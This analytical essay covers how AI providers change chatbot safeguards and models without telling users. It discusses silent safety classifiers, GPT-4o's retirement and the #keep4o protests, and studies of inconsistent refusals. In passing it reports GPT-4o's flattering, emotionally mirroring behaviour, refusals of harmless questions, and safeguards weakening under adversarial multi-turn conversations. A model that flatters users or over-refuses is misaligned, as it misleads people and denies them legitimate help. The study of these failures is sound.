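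Providers can separate the two groups better by learning who their users are. Anthropic planned to give some vetted biomedical researchers access without the biology safeguards, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes an invitation-only programme for security researchers who need more permissive models. Mowshowitz suggests approving users in advance, removing people from Fable 5 or banning their accounts. Vetting helps people backed by an institution but does nothing for unvetted students, and bans do little against the foreign adversaries Anthropic named as its main target.

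### Changes that cannot wait

Another argument is that silent updates let providers fix urgent problems without delay. If a provider discovered that its chatbot had begun giving dangerous replies to suicidal users, few people would want it to announce a correction and then wait two weeks to make it. In a similar case, Anthropic found while testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system instructions in its app, which a provider can do within hours.

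This is a good argument against a compulsory notice period, but it doesn't justify saying nothing afterwards. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US government export-control directive. That day, it put a notice at the top of the launch post, with an apology and a link to an explanation. The disruption was much worse than a change of tone, but users did not have to guess what had happened.

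Silence is easier to defend while a fix is incomplete. Announcing that a chatbot had been giving out dangerous information could send people looking for it before the provider had corrected every version. That reason no longer applies once the fix is finished. A more lasting reason is the number of changes. A provider that adjusts its classifiers every day would overwhelm users if it announced each adjustment, and most people don't need to know that a question about protein is no longer blocked. They do need to know about changes that would alter how they use the system, and someone at the company has to judge which changes those are.

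### Notices that feel like accusations

A notice can also hurt the person who gets it. Someone who has just told a chatbot about a terrible night may think a message about safety checks means they are dangerous or have done something wrong, and stop talking. This matters most for systems like ChatGPT's safety routing, which moves some emotional conversations to another model.

The direct evidence here is slight and comes from people who were not in distress. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* got a cybersecurity notice during an ordinary conversation about debugging and was surprised to find it "very jarring" and "kind of offensive". Another, who had triggered a safeguard with a psychology question, found the filters too obviously crude to take offence at. A notice that offends someone during debugging could plausibly do more harm to someone who already feels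 rejected.

How users react to a safety notice may depend heavily on its wording. An OpenAI help page lists an older message, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", and a newer one, "This request requires additional safety checks". The older message is about the user's record, while the newer one is about a single request and mentions the likely delay. According to the page, a notice does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation of its policies.

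A provider can also tell users that it has switched models without saying why. In Anthropic's apps, the fallback notice names the model that handled the request. A similar label on a reply to someone in distress would explain the change in tone without classifying the person. If the provider hides the switch, that person may take the sudden coldness as a personal rejection.

### Partial disclosure

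The most common compromise between full disclosure and secrecy is to announce the category of a safeguard but not its threshold. OpenAI's help page names cybersecurity and biological research as the areas in which some GPT-5.6 models run additional checks. The page says that the content of a request or a high volume of recent risky requests can trigger these checks, but it gives no numbers. OpenAI's developer documentation similarly refers to suspicious cybersecurity activity that exceeds a defined threshold.

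Announcing a safeguard without publishing its exact threshold addresses the worry that an exact announcement would show abusers where the line is. But if every flagged request produces a notice, abusers can still learn about the threshold by probing. OpenAI's system partly addresses this. After enough risky requests, it may check everything the account sends to the affected models for a time, which slows repeated attempts. However, a security professional doing legitimate work may trigger the same checks and then wait longer even for answers unrelated to security. OpenAI gives no fixed duration for these checks, so the user knows what is happening and roughly why, but not when it will end.

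Announcing a change after making it suits urgent fixes. The system card for Fable 5 has a changelog that records the replacement of the hidden safeguard and lists the sections Anthropic rewrote. A provider could also wait a week before telling a user that an answer was weakened, which would make probing the safeguard very slow. But an engineer who relied on the answer would find out only after spending the week on bad advice, so delayed notice is a poor substitute for immediate notice where people act on answers quickly.

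Outside auditors could check a hidden safeguard without revealing anything to adversaries. They could verify the 0.03 per cent figure, see whether the safeguard had spread to new subjects, and look for the abuses that worry Forethought, such as a company altering answers for one political party or under pressure from a government. They would have to examine the whole deployed system, since the same model behaves differently with a safeguard switched on. Forethought wants companies to start with public pledges against undisclosed interventions of this kind, so that employees could expose a company that broke its pledge, and expects outside verification to follow. It admits that pledges alone offer rather weak protection.

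Forethought's proposed pledge also requires companies to disclose conditional interventions prominently. That seems to allow a safeguard that a company announces on the front page but does not flag in each reply. Such a safeguard would be much easier to defend than the one Anthropic launched if its rate were audited and a visible version had to replace it by a set date. The engineer would know to be careful with advice about training runs, but would still not know whether this particular answer was one of the 300.

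## Should users be able to keep the version they know?

Even when a model's replacement is clearly announced, users lose the old version, and long-time users' mental models become partly out of date. Some users therefore want to choose when they move to a new version, or at least to have both for a while.

If the old and new versions overlapped for a while, such a user could give both the same request and see where they differ. When OpenAI retires a model that developers' software depends on, it advises them to try typical requests on the old and new models and compare the results before switching. Much of the case for continuity is that people who use the chat window should be able to make the same comparison.

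Others think a provider should move everyone to a safer model as soon as it has one. They don't consider users' attachment to the old model a reason to wait, and think it may be a symptom of what is wrong with that model. Both sides argue mainly from one case, OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI began replacing it with GPT-5, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe as a single system that switches automatically between models. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Willison pointed out that the older models disappeared from an account once it received GPT-5, with no transition period.

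Users protested on social media, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch usage before deciding how long to support it. By 12 August it was available on every paid plan, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* uses "default" to mean that GPT-4o appeared in the menu without users having to change a setting, though GPT-5 remained the standard model. The cheapest paid plan VentureBeat lists cost $20 a month, and free users did not get GPT-4o back.

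Subscribers did not get quite the same service back either. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. This safety routing affected the conversations in which GPT-4o's manner probably mattered most to people who used it as a confidant. OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

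On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and liked its warmth. It had since tried to build those qualities into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

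That figure probably understates the demand. If it is a share of all users, it counts free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. It also leaves out anyone who used the model only on other days. Though small, the share amounts to 100,000 people choosing GPT-4o for every 100 million who use ChatGPT on a given day.

The replacements for GPT-4o soon changed too. Three days before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its tone more "measured and grounded". It removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o, so anyone who had settled on GPT-5.1 as the warmer successor had to switch again.

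According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, users' old conversations stayed in ChatGPT, but newer models would answer from then on. In the terms of Fabes and colleagues, this was a constitutive change, because the model that had written the replies in those conversations was gone.

GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's API, which lets other software call its models, but this was not quite the model people had known in ChatGPT. Wu notes that on 17 February 2026 OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT, and that it never published a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o. The most recent fixed copy dates from November 2024. A user with some technical skill could therefore keep using an older GPT-4o, but only until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to withdraw it.

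### What the protesters asked for

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the first wave of protest. Lai collected the public English-language posts on X that used #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, a total of 1,482 from 381 accounts. Two researchers read them all and applied ten codes. They found relational attachment, such as describing GPT-4o as a friend, in 402 posts (27 per cent) and practical dependence on it in 192 (13 per cent), with 93 posts counted in both. About 59 per cent of the posts fitted none of the codes.

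Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment, so the protesters don't divide neatly into those who lost a work tool and those who lost a companion. Still, the two kinds of loss call for different remedies. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow. A few weeks' warning would have let that person finish a project and test a replacement. Another user wrote that a companion called Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o. For that user, a notice period only postpones the loss, though notice might still have helped the person who complained of never getting to say goodbye.

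Lai thinks this view of the companion helps explain why people protested instead of leaving. If users believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o, they could not rebuild it on another company's service, so their only option was to press OpenAI to reverse its decision.

Lai also tested whether losing a choice turned complaints into demands about rights. A program searched the posts for phrases about lost choice, which it graded from 0 to 3, and for language about rights or grief. Rights language appeared in 27.7 per cent of posts that mentioned any loss of choice and 14.9 per cent of the others, a ratio of 1.85 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). The rates of grief language did not clearly differ.

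This result is fragile. It comes largely from 31 posts that used words such as "forced", about half of which also used rights language. In the 41 posts that described a lost choice in milder terms, the rate was 14.6 per cent, no higher than average. Lai also drew the hypothesis from the same posts used to test it, and someone who complains of being forced is already close to complaining about rights. The test gives some evidence of how protesters argued, but very little of whether they would have accepted GPT-5 if OpenAI had let them choose it.

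Wu's study is much larger and continues through the retirement. It covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a small model related to the disputed one, to sort the posts by written rules, and 57,419 were clear enough to analyse. The most common main theme was OpenAI's response and whether people could trust the company (15.3 per cent), just ahead of experiences with GPT-4o (14.9 per cent). Next were user rights and AI governance (9.7 per cent), changes to the model's behaviour through means such as routing and safety mechanisms (7.9 per cent), and the handling of the transition, including the notice period (6.7 per cent). Only 2.3 per cent of posts were mainly about alternatives.

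Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46 per cent asked OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, and 42 per cent asked for access to GPT-4o. About 21 per cent objected to interventions in the model's behaviour, 20 per cent asked for more control over which model to use, and 12 per cent asked for a fairer transition, with reasonable notice and an adequate replacement. Only 3.5 per cent asked for long-term preservation, for example by publishing the model's weights so that people could run it themselves. A post could make several demands, but 15,947 posts made demands that did not include access, while 5,132 asked only for access.

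So even in a campaign to keep GPT-4o, much of the anger was about how OpenAI had treated its users. Better communication might have reduced that anger, but it would not have satisfied everyone, since about half of the posts that demanded a fairer transition also argued that GPT-4o had no equivalent replacement.

The exact percentages should be read with some caution because Wu has so far checked only the coding of people's reasons for wanting GPT-4o, not the coding of the themes or the demands. On a sample of 200 posts, five AI models and one human researcher agreed fairly well on the six main categories of reason, with kappa values between 0.61 and 0.72 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

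Neither study can show what ChatGPT users in general thought. People who preferred GPT-5, or never noticed the switch, had little reason to post under #keep4o. The accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each, so percentages of posts can't be read as percentages of people, and Lai warns that people may heighten their grief for a public audience. OpenAI's 0.1 per cent figure measures how many people selected the model but not how much they relied on it. Surveys of random samples of users before and after the change would have been far more informative than the posts or OpenAI's figure.

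Users have continued to complain about model retirements since GPT-4o's. In November 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans of GPT-5.6 were calling its retirement painful and its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. GPT-5.6 Sol had become available in ChatGPT only that July. Some users will probably object whenever a provider withdraws a popular model, even if it is only a few months old or lacks GPT-4o's reputation for warmth.

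### Attachment as a reason not to wait

The argument against letting users keep GPT-4o starts with a known fault in the model. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to the model because its answers had become too flattering and agreeable. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model's popularity is poor evidence that it is good for them. OpenAI later said that GPT-5's safety improvements included a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o.

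VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a stronger version of the argument, in which the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem. The model's training had made it prone to mirroring users' emotions and reinforcing delusions, which could look like care, and users fought its retirement because it had become so good at pleasing them.

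That last step doesn't follow, because people also protest when they lose a good doctor or a reliable tool. Protest alone therefore can't show whether an attachment is harmful or reasonable. If a provider takes silence to mean that nobody will miss the model, and protest to mean that the model has manipulated its users, nothing users do can count in favour of keeping it. The claim needs separate evidence of harm, such as a comparison between people who stayed with GPT-4o and similar people who moved to another model.

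A better argument against an overlap is that, if it is optional, the users most attached to the old model will probably be the last to leave it. If the old model's main danger is that it encourages dependence, the overlap would keep it available to the people it was most likely to hurt. A provider with good evidence of this danger would have a strong reason to keep the overlap short or not offer one.

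OpenAI did not act as though it faced an emergency of this kind. It kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six months after restoring it, and let business, enterprise and education customers use it inside Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) until 3 April 2026. In January it cited low usage, improved successors and the wish to concentrate on the models most people used, and did not say that GPT-4o was too dangerous to keep.

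### Were the newer models safer?

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models: o4-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, and GPT-5-mini, a small GPT-5 model. They used 14 scripted conversations, each with ten user messages written by a clinical psychologist. Eight were about mental health, including panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. The other six were about companionship, such as a lonely retiree's daily chats and a user who tries to manipulate the chatbot through guilt.

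Each model went through each conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies. Another language model then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures. These included advice safety, which meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional matters to professionals, and boundary safety, which meant keeping an appropriate relationship between a person and an AI.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Statistically significant difference |
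|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | Yes |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | No |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No |

The newer models noticed danger more often but did slightly worse on advice and reliability. Keeman and Keeman also combined the six measures into an overall score, with crisis detection counting for 30 per cent. The scores were 9.07, 9.14 and 9.20. Even with that weighting, the differences were not significant, so the study does not show that the newer models were safer overall.

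The two models differed widely in some conversations, which the overall averages don't show. When the 17-year-old began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6, and it failed to recognise the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8 in that conversation. In the conversation about panic attacks, however, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. On these results, an immediate switch to GPT-5-mini would have helped the teenager but might have given the person with panic attacks worse advice.

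GPT-4o was also much less predictable in a crisis. The standard deviation of its crisis-detection scores was 2.26, compared with 1.03 for GPT-5-mini. Many GPT-4o users described it as dependable, and they may have been right about its tone. But most users never see how a chatbot responds to an emergency, so a year of pleasant conversations would have taught them little about whether it would notice one.

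Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were mistaken in thinking the newer models had lost their empathy, but the study is too limited to establish that. The first author founded the company that owns the scoring system, and no human clinicians had checked its scores. All three models had instructions to be warm, and their empathy scores bunched just below nine, which left little room for a difference. The study also didn't include the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, or any users with months of chatbot history. A reply can also score nine for acknowledging someone's feelings without sounding like the chatbot that person knew.

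Keeman and Keeman suggest that the scores didn't match what users felt because GPT-4o varied more, so it occasionally gave strikingly sympathetic replies that people remembered. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's, and it never had a comparable following. They attribute this to o4-mini being mainly a developers' model that few ordinary users talked to. That may be true, but only research with users could establish whether it is.

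### What a user would actually keep

A provider could try to satisfy both sides by keeping the old model for ordinary conversations and routing dangerous ones to a newer model. OpenAI had roughly this arrangement from September 2025. Routing would have helped the teenager in the test if the classifier had caught the early messages, and it left everyone else with the model they had chosen. But it also made GPT-4o harder to predict. In Wu's study, 5,746 posts opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, which shows that many protesters did not regard a routed GPT-4o as the model they had asked to keep.

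Tone controls are another partial answer. OpenAI's settings let a user make a new model friendlier, which may be enough for someone who mainly misses the old model's manner. But if the new model sounds like the old one, the user may trust it with the same tasks, even though it may fail at different ones.

A model can behave differently even if its name stays in the menu. GPT-4o changed several times while people were using it. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on an answer in its "Extended" setting, and corrected the mistake 25 days later. A promise to keep a model the same would have to cover its settings and instructions as well as the model itself.

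Permanent access would be expensive, because the provider would have to run and secure every old model for a shrinking group of users. Publishing the weights would shift that cost to users, but the provider could then no longer correct a fault or direct a conversation about a crisis elsewhere. Lai proposes more modest measures, including archives, optional access to older models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. For most practical uses, keeping both versions available for a fixed month or two seems a reasonable compromise, because it gives people time to compare them and limits how long anyone uses a less safe one. That would be much less help to people who regard the model as irreplaceable.

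### Rules on withdrawal

How much warning users get has depended mostly on OpenAI's own decisions, and on which of its products they use.

| Withdrawal by OpenAI | Announced | Access ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | From 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
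| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5 in the API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
| GPT-4o in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

OpenAI has become more generous to ChatGPT users since August 2025, though fifteen days is a short time to call "plenty of notice". It still treats developers better, promising them at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. It emails the customers affected, and some can arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Enterprise and Edu organisations can also turn on selected older models for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

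Those promises aren't fully reliable. GPT-4o's API users got three months' notice and GPT-5's got six, even though GPT-4o looks like a generally available model. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference. Still, a published minimum lets customers plan, and complain if the company gives less notice. The safety exception also shows that a provider can promise notice without having to keep a dangerous model running. OpenAI could offer ChatGPT users the same terms.

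The law adds little protection for users in the United States. Two of the first state laws on companion chatbots are New York's, in force since November 2025, and California's SB 243, in force since January 2026. Both require operators to disclose that the companion is not human and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither requires operators to warn users before withdrawing a companion or replacing the model behind it.

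China's internet regulator went further in draft measures on humanlike AI services, published in December 2025. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft required providers to handle taking a function offline properly, through steps such as advance notice and a public statement. It set no minimum notice period, so a day's warning might have been enough. Because the draft dealt with functions going offline, a provider that replaced the model behind a companion but left the function running could have argued that it had not withdrawn anything.

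## Can people learn limits that vary from one attempt to the next?

How much users gain from notices, or from keeping an old model, depends partly on whether people can learn a limit that involves chance.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in 2019. Players watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each one was defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer, which the player could accept or override by pressing a "compute" button. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The game generated the right answers at random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves. They got feedback after every round and could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as small circles.

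The researchers hired 25 people for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. To remove people who weren't trying, they excluded the lowest-performing quarter, leaving about 19 per condition. This probably also removed some people who tried and failed, so the results may make the learning look easier than it was.

When Marvin's errors followed a consistent rule, players got better with practice. One player, whose Marvin failed on all small circles, first thought it failed only on the small red ones and lost money on the blue ones. This player made most of their mistakes before round 45. The researchers then made the rule less reliable in three ways.

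| Chance of error outside the rule | Chance of error inside the rule | Players' decisions over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Improved towards 100% correct |
| 0% | 85% | Improved towards 100% correct |
| 0% | 70% | Improved towards 100% correct |
| 15% | 85% | Stayed close to 50% correct |

So people could cope with some randomness in Marvin's errors as long as the errors all fell on one side of the boundary, though even then it made them wary. The 70 per cent condition had more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half the players accepted its advice. When errors fell on both sides, players hardly improved.

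A likely reason is that each mistake is much more informative when the errors are one-sided. If Marvin never fails outside the rule, a single failure on a small blue circle proves that the rule covers small blue circles. If Marvin also fails 15 per cent of the time outside the rule, that failure may have nothing to do with the rule. At that rate, if the rule covered a quarter of all objects, about a third of Marvin's mistakes would fall outside it, and a player who took each mistake as a clue would often be misled.

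The payoffs may also explain part of the result. In the two-sided condition, accepting Marvin's advice outside the rule earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions. Players who had worked out the rule therefore gained little by acting on it, and some may have pressed "compute" out of caution. The result also comes from small groups playing one game. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, still describes little earlier research comparing different patterns of AI error.

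### How far a safeguard resembles Marvin

A safety classifier that sometimes blocks harmless requests and sometimes misses harmful ones errs in both directions, like Marvin in the last condition. A user who tries to work out the rule gets misleading evidence from both refusals and answers, since neither shows whether the topic is allowed.

However, most users see only one kind of error. They send harmless requests and need to know which of these the chatbot will refuse. If it sometimes refuses questions about medication but never questions about recipes, the boundary is one-sided from the user's point of view. The experiment suggests that people could learn to expect some refusals when they ask about medication, though they might become too reluctant to ask. Stray refusals elsewhere, such as Fable 5's downgrade on the question about protein, put the user in the harder condition.

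Chatbot users have some advantages over the players. Marvin's rule was arbitrary, but anyone can guess that a chatbot is more likely to refuse a question about poisons than one about pasta. A refusal also usually delays users by only a few seconds, because they can try again.

In other ways the game was easier. Its rule never changed during play, and players always found out whether Marvin had been right. A chatbot user often gets no such feedback, and has no "compute" button that gives the right answer. The objects in the game also had only a few visible features, while messages to a chatbot can vary in far more ways. Players' scores generally fell as the researchers added features.

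### How consistent refusals are

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model treats the same request differently across attempts. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using every combination of five random seeds (starting points for the random choices) and four temperature settings. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Another language model judged whether each reply refused, complied or partly complied.

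With Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, the decision changed at least once in 20 attempts for 32 per cent of requests. This figure fell to 27.3 per cent when Larsen used a different model to judge the same replies. Under this second judge, the figures for the four models ranged from 18 to 28 per cent. The second judge sometimes gave different labels to identical replies, so some of the apparent changes came from the judging.

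Counting a request as inconsistent because one reply in 20 differs also sets a low threshold. Under the first judge, only 14.3 per cent of requests to Llama had fewer than 16 matching decisions out of 20. Many replies switched between a refusal and a cautious partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average across the four models fell from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent. The 20 attempts also mixed temperatures, which people using an ordinary chat window can't normally change. With the temperature fixed at its highest setting, between 13 and 24 per cent of requests got different decisions across five attempts.

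The inconsistency was concentrated in certain topics. Using a threshold of 16 matching decisions out of 20, Larsen classed 89 per cent of copyright requests as unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm. Someone could plausibly learn that these models respond inconsistently to requests for song lyrics but consistently to explicit requests concerning self-harm. But all the requests were meant to be harmful, so the study doesn't measure how often a model refuses someone who is only describing a bad day.

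Larsen's study is also a poor guide to the exact rates in current products. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and Larsen ran them without system instructions or separate classifiers. A classifier that scores the user's message before the model replies could make treatment more consistent, since the same message should get nearly the same score each time. If the classifier checks the model's reply instead, its scores would vary as the replies do.

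*BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as an agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. The benchmark measures how often attacks make a model behave unsafely. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved unsafely in 3 per cent of scenarios on a single run, but over ten runs it did so at least once in 11 per cent of them. For GPT-4o, the figures were 23 and 51 per cent.

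The failures were also concentrated in some scenarios. If every scenario had the same 3 per cent chance of failure on each run, about 26 per cent would have failed at least once in ten runs. Only 11 per cent did, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol handled most scenarios reliably and was erratic in a minority. Users could learn this pattern more easily than evenly spread failures, if they could recognise which scenarios were in the minority.

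Providers can't remove all the variation by turning off random sampling so that the model always chooses the most probable token. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12 to 58 per cent of replies generated this way were identical from one run to the next. The computer processes requests in batches, and a different batch changes the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then differs. Judgements of whether the model had refused changed in 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of cases.

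About as many of those changes went one way as the other, so a provider could measure the same overall refusal rate every week while individual users kept getting different decisions on the same request.

Whether a model refuses a request often depends more on wording than on chance. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured refusals of biology research requests under different framings. Depending on the framing, refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 percentage points for models from companies other than Anthropic, and by 6.7 points for Anthropic's models. A narrow range isn't always good for users, because a model that refused everything would have a range of zero. A user who rewords a refused request and gets an answer can easily put it down to luck, even when the model responds consistently to each wording.

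### Repeated questions about suicide

A model can also be consistently wrong. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites several studies that found only a weak correlation between consistency and correctness. The difference matters for questions about suicide.

In 2025, Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and colleagues published a test of 30 questions about suicide, which 13 clinicians had rated for risk. They put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the very-low-risk questions, and none of the three models directly answered the very-high-risk ones. ChatGPT directly answered 78 per cent of high-risk questions and 73 per cent of low-risk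 ones. It tended not to directly answer some harmless questions, including one about online resources for people with suicidal thoughts.

Much of this inconsistency may have been between questions instead of between attempts, although it looks like an error boundary with mistakes on both sides. A rate of 78 per cent could mean that ChatGPT answered each question 78 times in 100, or that it always answered most of them and never answered the others. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), one of the researchers said that ChatGPT had answered one high-risk question every time. A person who asked that question twice would have got an answer both times, but could not have inferred from this how ChatGPT would treat another question that clinicians considered equally risky.

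McBain's team ran the tests in October 2024, on models that are now old. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked three versions of GPT-5 the same 30 questions, 100 times each. The table gives the average percentage of direct answers.

| Clinicians' rating of risk | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 61.9 | 68.7 | 66.1 |
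| High | 33.6 | 78.8 | 56.2 |
| Very high | 0.0 | 13.7 | 0.2 |

Responses were again fairly predictable only at the extremes of risk. GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions directly more often than medium-risk ones. Almost all its direct answers to very high-risk questions were to a single question, which it answered directly 81 per cent of the time. The high-risk category had only five questions, so one question could move an average by up to 20 points.

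The differences between versions were at least as large as any inconsistency within one. A user who had learned how GPT-5 treated high-risk questions would have had little idea how GPT-5.1 would treat them. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes a competing mental-health chatbot. They tested the models through the API without system instructions, so ChatGPT may have responded differently. A direct answer is also not necessarily harmful. Even so, the three versions differed greatly when tested in the same way.

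### Long conversations

Users who keep one conversation going for weeks may also find that its limits change. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated how serious it was.

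Safeguards have also weakened in tests that use deliberately adversarial conversations. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, models' median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 6.5 and then 5.5 over three turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safety sometimes declined even when the simulated user became less aggressive. This suggests that growing pressure is not the whole explanation, but the experiments did not isolate the cause. Neither study shows how often safeguards weaken in ordinary conversations, where nobody is trying to defeat them.

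Such weakening would mislead long-term users. In a long conversation, the chatbot might gradually begin to discuss things it would have refused at the start, and the user would come to see this as normal. In a new chat, the original limits would apply again, and the user could easily mistake them for a new policy, although the provider had changed nothing and had intended those limits all along.

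OpenAI has since reported large improvements. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company said an updated GPT-5 was over 95 per cent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that further changes had improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A rate of 95 per cent can't rise by 50 per cent, so the two figures must come from different tests. The later announcement gives no starting rate, so the rise could have been from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90. The company's tests are deliberately hard, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* cautions that their error rates do not represent average use.

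The May update could also make ChatGPT safer but harder to predict. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations that raised a serious concern, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to such a concern. An ambiguous question could get a cautious reply because of something the user wrote in another chat days earlier. The caution may well be right, but the user may not connect the two conversations, and the same question may get an ordinary answer once the summary expires.

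### What one user can infer

Even when a safeguard's refusal rate stays constant, chance makes a person's own record hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain harmless request 20 per cent of the time, and a user sends it ten times. The chance of no refusals is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 per cent, and the chance of ten refusals is practically zero. So the user has an 89 per cent chance of getting some refusals and some answers.

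Different users would also see different results. About one user in nine would see no refusals, while one in eight would see at least four. If they discussed it online, a user with no refusals might say the chatbot always answers this request, and one with four might suspect a crackdown, although the same safeguard had handled both. A user who saw exactly two refusals would estimate the rate correctly but have no good reason to be confident in it, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for two refusals in ten attempts runs from about 3 to 56 per cent.

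Detecting a silent update is harder still. Suppose a provider changes a safeguard so that it refuses 15 per cent of a user's conversations on some subject instead of 5 per cent. The user wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing one where none exists. The standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, gives the number of conversations needed on each side of the change:

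n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With rates of 0.05 and 0.15, n is roughly 140. The user would need about 140 conversations before the change and another 140 after it, and could expect 7 refusals in the first group and 21 in the second. At one conversation an evening, that would take more than nine months. The provider would have to change nothing else in that time, and the user would have to know when the change happened, record every conversation and keep asking similar things. Hardly anyone does this, so one user can rarely prove a silent update of this size.

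Larger changes are much easier to detect. If the refusal rate rose from 5 to 50 per cent, about 15 conversations before the change and 15 after would be enough. Users who noticed an abrupt change could therefore be right even if they hadn't kept careful records, but they can neither establish nor rule out moderate changes.

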